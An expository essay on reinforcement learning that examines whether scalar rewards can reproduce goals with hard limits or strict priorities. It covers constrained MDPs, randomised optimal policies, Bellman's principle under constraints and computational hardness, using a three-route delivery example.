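# Hard constraints and lexical priorities that no scalar reward reproduces

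## Rewards, policies and what it means to reproduce a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions to take. In its standard form, someone states the agent's goal as a reward, which is one number per step, and the agent looks for the way of acting that gives the largest total. Cognitive scientists use the same mathematics to describe goal-directed behaviour in people and animals.

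Some goals are hard to express as a single scalar reward. A doctor may want to cure as many patients as possible while keeping the rate of a dangerous side effect under a limit. A car designer may put pedestrian safety strictly before speed, so that no amount of time saved justifies any added risk. Neither goal is obviously a matter of maximizing a total. Engineers have built other formalisms for such cases, using limits, priorities, or several separate rewards. Moral philosophers have long argued over a related question, whether a ban on harming people is a very large weight to be balanced against other results or a different kind of consideration. How far a single reward can reproduce such goals depends on what counts as a reward and what it means to reproduce a goal.

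### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) presents it as a loop in which, at each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is always a single number. The probabilities of the next states, called transition probabilities, have the Markov property, meaning that they depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this property as a requirement on the state description rather than a claim about the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

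One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, which earns a reward of −3. By choosing −3, the designer makes one rescue cancel the reward from three cans, even though rescues and cans are different sorts of things.

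A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, and a randomised policy assigns probabilities to several. A policy may also depend on history, as when the robot searches on a low battery only if its last search went well. To compare policies, researchers compute the expected return, which for a policy π is

J(π) = E_π [ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

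Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the subscripts count time steps. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the sum. E_π is the average over all the runs that can occur when the agent follows π. If r is replaced by a cost, such as 1 whenever someone comes to harm, the same formula gives the expected cost of the policy.

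If an agent has a single reward and finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that ignores history is optimal from every starting state, as Szepesvári (2020) points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Such a policy is called uniformly optimal. The agent therefore doesn't need to remember its history or choose actions at random, though this may change once the problem includes a limit on harm.

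### One number for every goal

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, put forward in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Sutton and Barto grant that this may look limiting at first, and respond with examples. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly can give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. A chess program can receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An exercise in the same chapter invites students to look for clear exceptions to the framework.

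Limits and strict priorities are good candidates for goals that no scalar reward reproduces. When a designer adds up benefits and harms with fixed weights, enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Under a limit, harm doesn't count until it reaches the limit, and past that point no benefit can outweigh it. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a survivable limit. They argue that many bodily drives have this form, since variables such as temperature have lethal bounds, and an animal does well to stay inside them rather than maximize any one variable.

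Strict priority also differs from trading one goal against another. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) describe a four-step planning problem in which leaving certain states carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one starting state, going left is safer than going right, so the optimal agent goes left and gives up a large reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right and collects more reward. At every fork it has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and the reward counts only when the probabilities tie. Merging the two into one number requires deciding how much reward makes up for a small loss of safety, but under a strict priority no amount does.

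Researchers disagree about whether such cases refute Sutton's hypothesis. Skalse and Abate argue in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that goals with several objectives, among others, disprove it mathematically. Szepesvári distinguishes two readings. If the hypothesis is advice that the field will progress fastest by concentrating on single-objective problems for now, constrained problems do not count against it. But they directly contradict the stronger claim that one reward function suffices for any problem an intelligent agent might face. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than calling it true or false. They model a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories (everything the agent observes and does), and prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preference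 satisfies five axioms. Goals with a limit can break two of these axioms, and the hypothesis fails for those that do. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that some constrained goals have no scalar reward, and they differ on whether a preference that breaks the axioms counts as a goal. People routinely state such preferences in safety rules and budgets, so it would be odd to settle the dispute by refusing to call them goals.

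### Three routes

A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A delivery vehicle must cross a town once by one of three routes. The reward measures only the value of an early delivery, and the chance of harming someone is listed in a separate column.

| Route | Reward | Chance of harming someone |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4% |
| Medium | 7 | 1% |
| Slow | 4 | 0% |

As an MDP, this has one state and three actions. The run ends after one action, so discounting has no effect. There are three deterministic policies, one for each route, and infinitely many randomised ones. A vehicle that chooses Medium or Slow with equal probability earns 5.5 on average and harms someone on 0.5% of its trips.

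Suppose the vehicle's owner has one of three goals. She may want the most reward with harm at 2% or less on average. This is an expected-cost constraint, which limits the average over all trips but cannot limit a single trip, on which the vehicle either harms someone or does not. She may instead put avoiding harm strictly first, so that a policy with less harm is always better and reward decides only between policies whose harm is exactly equal. Or she may ban a route, say Fast, and want the most reward from a vehicle that never takes it. The ban is an act constraint. It applies to the action regardless of Fast's 4% harm rate, and would still hold if a new braking system cut that rate to zero. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) represents the agent's mission with the reward and the norm with a separate logical constraint.

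### When a reward reproduces a goal

The numbers in a reward function mean nothing by themselves. Doubling every reward in the table doesn't change the vehicle's choices. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the sentences of a language, because two reward functions that order the policies in the same way are two ways of writing the same thing. Whether a reward reproduces a goal therefore depends on whether it leads to the right choices or comparisons, which can mean several things.

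On the most lenient reading, a reward reproduces a goal if the policy the designer wants is among the optimal ones. A reward of zero for everything meets this standard, because it makes every policy optimal. A stricter reading requires the wanted policy to be the only optimum, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find even this question close to trivial. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 for any other. Any policy that departs from it in a state the agent actually reaches then does worse. This method covers only deterministic policies, so it does not apply to a goal whose best policies randomise.

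A stricter reading applies when several policies are acceptable. It requires the reward's optimal policies to be exactly the acceptable ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found goals that no reward captures in this sense if the reward depends only on the latest step. One of their examples has two states, with the same two actions available in each, and the agent must use a different action in each state. Either assignment will do, so two of the four deterministic policies are acceptable. If a reward makes both of them optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, because one of the two policies uses it there. Any combination of the actions is then optimal, including the two unacceptable policies that repeat the same action. For the same reason, no such reward captures the goal of moving in one constant direction on a grid when the agent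 may choose any direction.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Rewards can capture more goals under this version. If, in the two-state case, the only unacceptable policy is the one that takes the second action in both states, no reward can make the other three equally good and that one worse, but a reward for the first action makes it the worst of the four. The researchers also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, testing 200 sets per setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no reward that fitted. All these results concern deterministic policies. The three-route example has only three of these, but a goal with an average limit also applies to every mixture of them.

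On the most demanding reading, a reward reproduces a goal only if it ranks all policies, good and bad, as the goal does. Skalse and Abate adopt this reading, as do Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of stating objectives. They do so because a learning algorithm seldom finds the optimal policy in a complicated environment. The designer usually ends up with an imperfect policy, so the reward should rank the better of two imperfect policies higher.

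The argument is good, but the demand presupposes a full ranking of policies, which not every goal provides. Strict priority does provide one, since any two policies can be compared by harm and then, if they tie, by reward. But the owner who asks for the most reward with harm at 2% or less has not said how to rank two policies that harm people on 3% and 4% of trips, since both exceed the limit. Skalse and Abate fill the gap by stipulating that among policies over the limit, the one nearer to it is better. This is sensible, but it adds to what the owner asked for. A ban on Fast leaves a similar gap, since the ban alone does not imply that taking the route on one trip in ten is better than taking it on one in five. For such goals, a proof that no reward yields the full ranking may count against the stipulated part of the ranking as much as against the goal itself.

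The readings run from strict to lenient. A reward that ranks all policies correctly also has the right optima, and if a reward has exactly the right optima, every wanted policy is among them. An impossibility result is therefore strongest for the lenient reading, and a positive result is strongest for the full ranking.

A reward may have to work in one environment or in many. If the designer knows the one environment the agent will face, and the problem is finite, Abel and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a given set of acceptable policies or establishes that none exists. But finding such a reward may achieve little. A designer who has already worked out the best route from the table can simply reward the vehicle for taking it, and that reward specifies the route without representing the limit or the harm that determined it. Bowling and colleagues similarly object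 that a goal consisting of a required policy leaves the agent with nothing to work out. They define goals as preferences over histories, with no mention of an environment, so a reward that fits the preference can be used in any environment the agent faces.

"In all environments" is ambiguous. When Subramani and colleagues call one formalism at least as expressive as another, they mean that in every environment the first can produce every ranking the second can. The designer may still write a new reward for each environment. Finding one reward that works in every environment is much harder. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, no single reward suits all of several environments, even though each environment has a suitable reward.

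Suppose roadworks raise the delivery vehicle's harm on Medium from 1% to 3%. The owner's instruction to keep harm to at most 2% on average stays the same, but a reward fitted to the old figures may now lead the vehicle over the limit. A heavy penalty on harm can also make the right route optimal in one town and the wrong route optimal in the next. Even in the first town, it can rank the suboptimal policies in the wrong order. Whether the penalty reproduces the owner's goal depends on which of these failures matter to her.

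## Constrained Markov decision processes and why their best policies randomise

The owner who wants the most reward with harm at 2% or less on average has set her vehicle a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject is the standard reference. A CMDP keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, and adds K cost functions c₁, …, c_K with limits d₁, …, d_K. It also needs a starting distribution μ, which gives the probability of beginning in each state. The problem is to

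maximise J(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁, …, C_K(π) ≤ d_K

Here C_k(π) is the expected cost of π under c_k, and both C_k(π) and J(π) now average over the possible starting states. Any policy is allowed, including one that randomises or depends on the full history. When K is zero, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

Every limit in a CMDP is a constraint on expected cost, and discounting applies to harm as well as to reward. With γ = 0.9, an injury ten steps from now counts for about 35% of an injury today. A designer who objects can fix the number of steps and drop the discounting.

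Limits are often easier to choose than weights. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials*, Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024) use a CMDP to decide which of two treatments the next patient in a trial receives. Their policy maximises the expected number of successful treatments, subject to limits that keep the false positive rate low and the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real difference) high. Baas and colleagues prefer limits to penalties partly because a designer knows in advance that a limit will rule out some policies, whereas the effect of a penalty is harder to foresee.

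### Occupancy measures

Policies that react to the whole history are too numerous to search one by one. Occupancy measures make the search manageable. The occupancy measure of a policy is

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ·P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²·P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

This is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. To get the expected return, one multiplies each share by its reward and adds:

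(1 − γ) · J(π) = Σ ν(s, a) · r(s, a)

The same formula with c_k in place of r gives each expected cost. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and expected costs, even if they behave differently in other ways.

Suppose the delivery vehicle makes one trip a day, with γ = 0.9, and alternates between Fast and Slow, starting with Fast. The share of Fast is 0.1 · (1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …) = 10/19, or about 53%. A vehicle with no memory that takes Fast with probability 10/19 each morning and Slow otherwise has the same shares, and therefore the same expected reward and expected harm.

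This replacement is always possible. Szepesvári gives the proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Take any policy, work out its occupancy measure, and write ν(s) for the total share of state s over all actions. Then define a new policy that looks only at the current state and chooses action a with probability

π′(a | s) = ν(s, a) / ν(s)

In states that the old policy never visits, the new one may do anything. The shares of the old policy satisfy a balance condition, because the agent can only be in a state by starting there or by arriving from somewhere else:

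ν(s) = (1 − γ) · μ(s) + γ · Σ ν(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

In each state, the new policy divides its time among the actions in the same proportions as the old one. The state shares of both policies therefore solve the same system of linear equations. Since γ is less than 1, that system has only one solution, so the shares are equal. The proof shows that stationary policies, which depend only on the current state but may randomise, are enough for any CMDP whose reward and costs share one discount factor.

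The randomising policy matches the alternating one only on average. The alternating vehicle never takes Fast two days in a row, while the randomising one will occasionally take it every day for a week. This difference matters to an owner who cares about what happens within a single run.

### The linear program and the number of coin tosses

The reward, the costs and the balance condition are all linear in ν. A CMDP is therefore a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear function under linear equations and inequalities:

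maximise Σ ν(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to

- the balance condition for every state,
- Σ ν(s, a) · c_k(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · d_k for every cost k,
- ν(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

A computer solves this for the shares, and dividing each ν(s, a) by ν(s) turns them back into a policy.

The form of the program also shows how much the agent needs to randomise. The shares that meet all the conditions form a solid with flat sides, and a linear function over such a solid reaches its maximum at some corner. At a corner, the number of positive shares is at most the number of conditions, not counting the requirement that shares can't be negative. There are |S| balance conditions, one for each state, and K cost limits, so at most |S| + K pairs of state and action have a positive share. If the agent visits every state, it needs at least one action in each, which accounts for |S| of the pairs and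 leaves at most K. (Unvisited states don't change the result, since their balance conditions drop out along with their actions.) The agent therefore needs at most K extra actions, spread over at most K states, and without cost limits it can act deterministically, as in any ordinary MDP.

Feinberg and Shwartz proved this bound in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) for a broader class of problems that allows infinitely many states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* has a matching result for agents that maximise a long-run average instead of a discounted sum. Because the bound applies only to the number of actions, an agent that randomises in a single state may still have to do so every time it returns there. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore describe a second kind of optimal policy, which randomises only up to a certain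 step and then follows a fixed deterministic rule. The number of limits caps how much such a policy randomises on any run, but the agent has to keep track of the time. The agent can also randomise just once, at the start, by drawing one of at most K + 1 deterministic policies and following it for the whole run.

### The three routes under a 2% limit

The three-route example has one state and one limit, so some optimal policy uses at most two routes. Writing f, m and s for the probabilities of Fast, Medium and Slow, the owner's problem is to

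maximise 10f + 7m + 4s subject to f + m + s = 1 and 4f + m ≤ 2

with harm in percentage points. Taking Medium every time earns 7 and uses only one of the two points of harm allowed. Each trip moved from Medium to Fast adds 3 to the reward and 3 points to the harm, so the vehicle can move a third of its trips before it reaches the limit. The result is Fast with probability 1/3 and Medium with probability 2/3:

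- reward: (10 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 8
- harm: (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2%

Using Slow can't improve on this. Moving a trip from Medium to Slow lowers harm by one point and reward by 3, and using that point of harm for Fast trips adds back only 1.

Fast breaks the limit, so the best deterministic policy is Medium, with a reward of 7. Randomising adds one unit of reward because no route has a risk of exactly 2%, so the vehicle can use up the allowance only by mixing a route above the limit with one below it. On a third of its trips, it then runs a 4% risk, twice the figure in the owner's instruction.

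The coin is unnecessary if the environment is random enough. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) proves that, under some technical conditions, a deterministic optimal policy exists if the starting distribution and the transitions are atomless, meaning that no single state has a positive probability. Suppose the vehicle records exactly when it departs, and departures are spread evenly over each minute. It can then take Fast if it leaves in the first twenty seconds of the minute and Medium otherwise. This policy is deterministic and has the same averages as the coin.

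### Why the starting distribution matters

In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal from every starting state, so the agent can ignore how it reached its current state. A constraint can make that history matter. Szepesvári shows this with two states, L and R, and two rewards, one to maximise and one whose average must be at least zero. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step counts. An agent in L can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move to R, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. An agent that starts in R must stay there, and earns +1 on both.

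Let β be the probability of starting in L, and p the probability that an agent in L stays. The expected main reward is 1 − βp, so the agent wants p to be small. The second reward averages β(p − 1) + (1 − β), and for β above one half, keeping this at zero or more requires

p ≥ (2β − 1) / β

The agent does best by staying with exactly that probability. It should stay a third of the time if β is 0.6 and two-thirds of the time if β is 0.75. Runs that start in R build up a surplus of the second reward, which can offset a shortfall in runs that start in L. The more often runs start in L, the less surplus there is for each of them.

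With β = 0.6, the best policy randomises and earns 0.8 on the main reward. The only deterministic policy within the limit always stays, and it earns 0.4. As β falls towards one half, the loss from ruling out randomisation approaches the full difference between the best and worst policies in the problem.

Always staying is nevertheless optimal for an agent that knows where it starts. From L it is the only policy within the limit, and from R the agent has no choice to make. A policy can thus be optimal from each known starting state and still do badly when the start is uncertain. This cannot happen in an ordinary MDP, because the return from an uncertain start is a weighted average of the returns from each state. Under a limit, an uncertain start also lets the agent offset higher costs from one starting state with lower costs from another. An agent in L therefore has to know how likely it was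 to start there, as well as its current state, to work out what to do.

### Planning ahead and planning again

The same dependence can make an agent's later judgement conflict with its plan. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the delivery vehicle has a quiet day, when only Slow is open, or a busy day, when all three routes are open. The owner again wants average harm to be at most 2%, now measured over both kinds of day. Quiet days cause no harm, so harm on busy days can average 4%, and the best plan is to take Fast on every busy day. Average reward is (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 and average harm is exactly 2%.

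If the vehicle plans again when the busy day arrives, with a 2% limit for that day, it will reject Fast as a fixed choice and go back to the mixture of one-third Fast and two-thirds Medium. Both this calculation and the earlier one are correct. A vehicle that replans every morning earns 6 on average and harms someone on 1% of its trips.

Most methods for solving MDPs rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a CMDP's only optimal policy can violate this principle. The problem arises when the process can settle permanently into one of several separate groups of states and the limit applies to the average over all runs. Haviv noted that the problem disappears if the limit applies within every run.

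Chong, Miller and Adaska answered Haviv in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). They questioned why the rest of the plan should be optimal for the *same* problem, and proved that an optimal policy remains optimal at every state it can reach, provided the limit changes along the way. On the busy morning, the appropriate limit is 4%, the amount the overall plan had set aside for such a day, and Fast is the best choice under that limit.

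The calculation is correct, but the 4% depends on a quiet day that didn't happen. The vehicle can't work out that figure from the road conditions that morning, so it has to take it from the plan. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the owner set the limit. If an insurer caps her total number of accidents, 4% on busy days is correct, and a vehicle that replans every morning gives up reward to reduce harm further than anyone asked. If she meant that no one on the road should face a risk above 2% on any day, she should not have stated the limit as an average over days.

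The conflict can be severe when the agent learns something on the way. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that has to cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it reports rocks in A, the expected cost of A rises to 8, but the optimal policy still enters A. The policy meets the limit because the sensor was equally likely to report no rocks, which would have lowered the expected cost to 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is 5.

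Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". In a simplified version of the problem, the plan through A has an expected reward of 12, and choosing B from the start earns 10. A rover that starts on the plan through A and replans after an unfavourable report switches to B, and on average it earns less than if it had chosen B at once. The plan through A involves no random choices, so a ban on randomising would not prevent this behaviour.

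Ho and colleagues fix this by imposing the limit again at every point the agent can reach. After any history, the expected total cost of what the agent has already done and will still do must stay within the original limit. They prove that Bellman's principle holds again under this rule, and that if any policy meets the rule, some optimal policy is deterministic. In their experiments, policies for ordinary constrained problems often showed the self-destructive behaviour, while policies under the new rule avoided it and collected competitive rewards.

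The repair also changes the answer to the three-route problem. Once the vehicle has chosen Fast, its expected harm is 4%, even if the coin toss could have led to another route. The rule therefore forbids Fast, and the vehicle takes Medium, with a reward of 7. It also takes Medium on a busy day. The three ways of applying a 2% limit to quiet and busy days compare as follows.

| How the 2% limit applies | Choice on a busy day | Average reward | Average harm |
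|---|---|---|---|
| Once, over both kinds of day | Fast | 7 | 2% |
| Afresh each morning | 1/3 Fast, 2/3 Medium | 6 | 1% |
| After every event, including the vehicle's own choice | Medium | 5.5 | 0.5% |

Under the strictest version, a safe outcome that might have occurred can't justify a dangerous one that did, even if the vehicle's own coin flip decided between them. A sure constraint, under which no delivery may ever harm anyone, would be stricter still and would leave only Slow, with a reward of 4. Ho and colleagues consider limits on the worst case too cautious for an agent that can't observe its situation directly, since it can seldom rule out every bad possibility.

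### Computing the best randomised policy

For a limit on the average, the best randomised policy is easy to compute. Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method showed that a computer can solve any linear program in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But size here includes the number of digits in the data. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the ellipsoid method performs more arithmetic operations when the numbers take longer to write down. For a town with the same routes, solving the problem with a harm rate of 1.0372% could therefore take more steps than with one of 1%. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm doesn't depend on the number of digits, and whether such an algorithm existed for linear programming was one of the big open problems in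 optimisation.

Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. In 2020, Szepesvári had listed it as an open question whether such an algorithm exists for finite CMDPs with a fixed discount factor. Every such CMDP can be written as a linear program, so the new algorithm settles the question.

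The approach depends on a common discount factor. An owner might refuse to discount future injuries at the same rate as future profits. Each rate then has its own occupancy measure, so the problem no longer reduces to one set of shares. Feinberg proved that when a CMDP has many limits, each with a different discount factor, even deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard. No polynomial-time method can decide this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

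### Objections to the coin

Many designers would rather not use the best policy if it chooses actions at random. Szepesvári mentions autonomous driving and a website that randomises what each customer sees as cases in which people will ask who is accountable, whether anyone can reproduce a decision, and how to explain it. Recording the pseudorandom numbers makes decisions reproducible, since an investigator can rerun the software and get the same choice, but it doesn't settle who is accountable or how to explain the choice. Someone injured on a Fast trip will want to know why the vehicle took a route with a 4% risk, and the true answer is that a random draw selected it.

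Replacing the coin with a deterministic rule that keeps the same mixture doesn't help much. The vehicle could take Fast on every third trip, or whenever it leaves in the first twenty seconds of a minute. Both rules are reproducible, but the injured person has no better explanation than before. The decision to use up an allowance by making some trips riskier than others still needs defending, and the coin is only one way to carry it out.

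Choosing at random can be justified, as it is in medicine. Baas and colleagues point out that the randomised controlled trial is the accepted standard for testing a treatment. Random allocation makes the treatment groups comparable, which is a reason a doctor can give the patient. The vehicle's owner can say only that the mixture earns 8 where Medium earns 7. That reason may be enough for a website that shows different customers different pages, but it looks weak for a choice between levels of physical danger.

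### The price of a deterministic policy

An owner who insists on a deterministic policy loses some reward, and in larger problems she may be unable to find the best such policy, or any that meets her limits. In the three-route example she can try each route, but a problem with 50 states and three actions in each has about 7 × 10²³ deterministic policies. Ordinary MDPs have just as many and are still easy to solve. With limits added, every known method comes close to searching through the policies in the worst case.

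Szepesvári sketches the proof, which goes back to Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000). It starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a set of towns joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In the corresponding Markov decision process, each town is a state and each road out of it is an action. The agent starts in one chosen town and receives a reward of 1 every time it leaves that town.

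A deterministic agent always takes the same road out of a given town. It therefore either never comes back to the start, and collects 1 in all, or comes back every m steps, and collects

1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1 / (1 − γᵐ)

Under a deterministic policy, each loop length gives a different total. With N towns, a total of exactly 1 / (1 − γᴺ) means that the agent returns to the start every N steps. It can't pass through any town twice in between, because it would then repeat the same stretch for ever and never reach the start, so it must visit every town once. Two limits, one requiring at least this total and the other at most this total, fix the total at this value. Some deterministic policy meets both limits if and only if the round trip exists, so any quick method for finding such policies would also quickly solve the problem of the towns.

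Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can meet the limits without making the round trip. Take three towns and γ = 1/2, so that the required total is 8/7. An agent that returns to the start every two steps collects 4/3, and one that never returns collects 1. If the map allows both, an agent that chooses the first with probability 3/7 and the second with probability 4/7 collects 8/7 on average. The linear program finds such mixtures easily, but finding one doesn't show whether the round trip is possible.

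The reduction needs two limits. With only one, a designer can quickly check whether any deterministic policy meets it by finding the policy with the lowest cost. McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best such policy is still NP-hard. Randomising makes the problem tractable only for limits on an average. McMahan observes that the problem remains hard, even for agents that may randomise, if the limit is on the probability of going over a budget or must hold in every run.

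McMahan shows that a policy is much easier to find if it may slightly exceed the limits. For a fixed number of limits, his algorithm runs in polynomial time. It either correctly reports that no policy meets the limits or returns one whose reward is at least as high as that of the best policy within them and whose costs exceed them by at most a chosen small amount ε. The algorithm covers deterministic policies under several limits on averages, a case that had been open for over a decade. It also covers limits on the probability of going over budget and limits that must hold in every run.

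The algorithm gives the agent a budget of expected cost, which the agent divides in advance among the states it might reach next. The cost of the present action plus the probability-weighted average of the next states' budgets may not exceed the agent's current budget. On the morning of the coin toss, the delivery vehicle has a budget of 2%. It can assign 0% to a quiet day and 4% to a busy one, since these average 2%. The budget is part of the state, so on a busy day the state shows that the vehicle may take Fast, and replanning no longer conflicts with the original plan. The result is an ordinary MDP, except that the agent has an enormous number of ways to divide its budget. The algorithm keeps this number manageable by rounding to multiples of a small unit, which causes the possible excess ε.

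Exceeding a limit on harm is awkward, but the owner can keep the policy within 2% by setting the limit at 2% minus ε. The guarantee on reward then compares the policy only with others that meet the tighter limit. Because there are gaps between the harm rates that deterministic policies can achieve, a small tightening can exclude the best one that meets the 2% limit. If Medium caused harm on exactly 2% of trips, even the smallest margin would allow the algorithm to return Slow.

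## Why no scalar reward singles out the constrained optimum

An owner who accepts the coin still can't replace the limit with a single reward and rely on an ordinary learning algorithm to teach the vehicle to take Fast on a third of its trips and Medium on the rest. Some rewards make that mixture optimal, but every one of them makes it equally good to take Fast on every trip.

### The optimal policies of a scalar reward

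Under a scalar reward, each action a in each state s has a value, Q*(s, a), which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on. The best actions in a state are those with the highest Q*, and there may be several. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward exactly when it consists of all the policies, including randomised ones, that choose only from a fixed list of permitted actions, with at least one per state.

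The proof is short. Given a reward, the permitted actions are the best ones. A policy that takes only best actions loses nothing at any step, while a policy that sometimes takes a worse one loses something each time. Conversely, given a list, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others has the right optimal set. (This describes policies that are optimal from every state. If only the start matters, a policy may also do anything it likes in states it never reaches.)

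If an optimal policy randomises between two actions in some state, both actions must be best there. Always taking either one is then also optimal, as is any other mixture of the two, so a randomised policy can never be the only optimum. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a policy that no reward can single out.

For the delivery vehicle, let r_F, r_M and r_S be any rewards for Fast, Medium and Slow. The mixture earns

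r_F / 3 + 2r_M / 3

and this is the maximum only if r_F = r_M and r_S is no higher. One such reward takes the original figures and subtracts 1 for each percentage point of harm, which gives 6 for Fast, 6 for Medium and 4 for Slow. The mixture earns 6. But a vehicle that always takes Fast also earns 6, and it harms people at twice the permitted rate. This reward therefore reproduces the owner's goal only on the most lenient reading.

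Small estimation errors also break the tie. A learning algorithm has to estimate each route's value from experience, and if its estimates are 6.01 for Fast and 5.99 for Medium, it will take Fast every time. The owner could prevent this by raising the reward for Medium a little, but then Medium becomes the only optimum, so the mixture is no longer optimal.

Some limits don't cause this problem. If the owner lowers her limit to 1%, the best policy is to take Medium every time. A reward that subtracts 2 per point of harm singles out this policy, because it gives 2 for Fast, 5 for Medium and 4 for Slow.

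Even then, no reward ranks all the other policies correctly. Under the 1% limit, Slow must rank above Fast, which breaks the limit. But taking Fast a quarter of the time and Slow otherwise causes exactly 1% harm and earns 5.5, so this mixture must rank above Slow, which earns 4. No reward can meet both requirements, because a reward that ranks Slow above Fast also ranks Slow above every mixture of the two. This contradiction relies on ranking policies within the limit above those outside it, but not on how two policies that both break the limit are ranked.

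Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no scalar reward reproduces the ranking of a constrained objective. This follows from their theorem that only linear weightings of several rewards reduce to a single reward. The trivial cases are those where the limit makes no difference, because every policy meets it or none does, and those where the reward and the constrained quantity already rank all policies the same way.

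### Paying the agent to follow the policy

A common reply is that any behaviour maximises some reward, since the designer can reward the agent for doing whatever the policy prescribes. This is correct for deterministic policies, and it works in practice. Abel and colleagues tried it on a small grid with a goal square, a fire square and a 35% chance that any move slips sideways. They specified two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Their algorithm compares the occupancy measures of these policies with those of policies that differ from them in a single action, and uses a linear program to find rewards that give the acceptable policies higher expected returns. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, quickly learned an acceptable policy from this reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the policy it learned did not quite match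 an acceptable one.

The reply also covers policies that depend on history, provided that the state includes a record of the past. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the vehicle alternates between Medium and Fast, starting with Medium. Its discounted share of Fast is

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

so it has the same expected reward and expected harm as the coin. Once the state shows which route the vehicle took last, this schedule is an ordinary deterministic policy, and a reward for keeping to it has no other optimum. In fact, a step in one of Skalse and Abate's proofs shows that whenever γ is at least 1/2, some fixed schedule of two actions achieves any desired share exactly. An owner who cares only about averages can accept such a schedule, although she has to solve the constrained problem herself before she can write the reward.

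The reply fails because no reward makes the coin toss itself the only optimal policy. A reward of 1 for Fast and 1 for Medium gives every mixture of the two the same reward. If the designer instead rewards Fast more when the vehicle has rarely taken it, Fast is strictly best after some histories and Medium after others, so the optimal policy is again a schedule. Including the whole history in the state does not help, because Skalse and Abate's result also applies to the enlarged states. If tossing a coin is optimal in some state, both actions must be equally good there, so always choosing one of them is also optimal.

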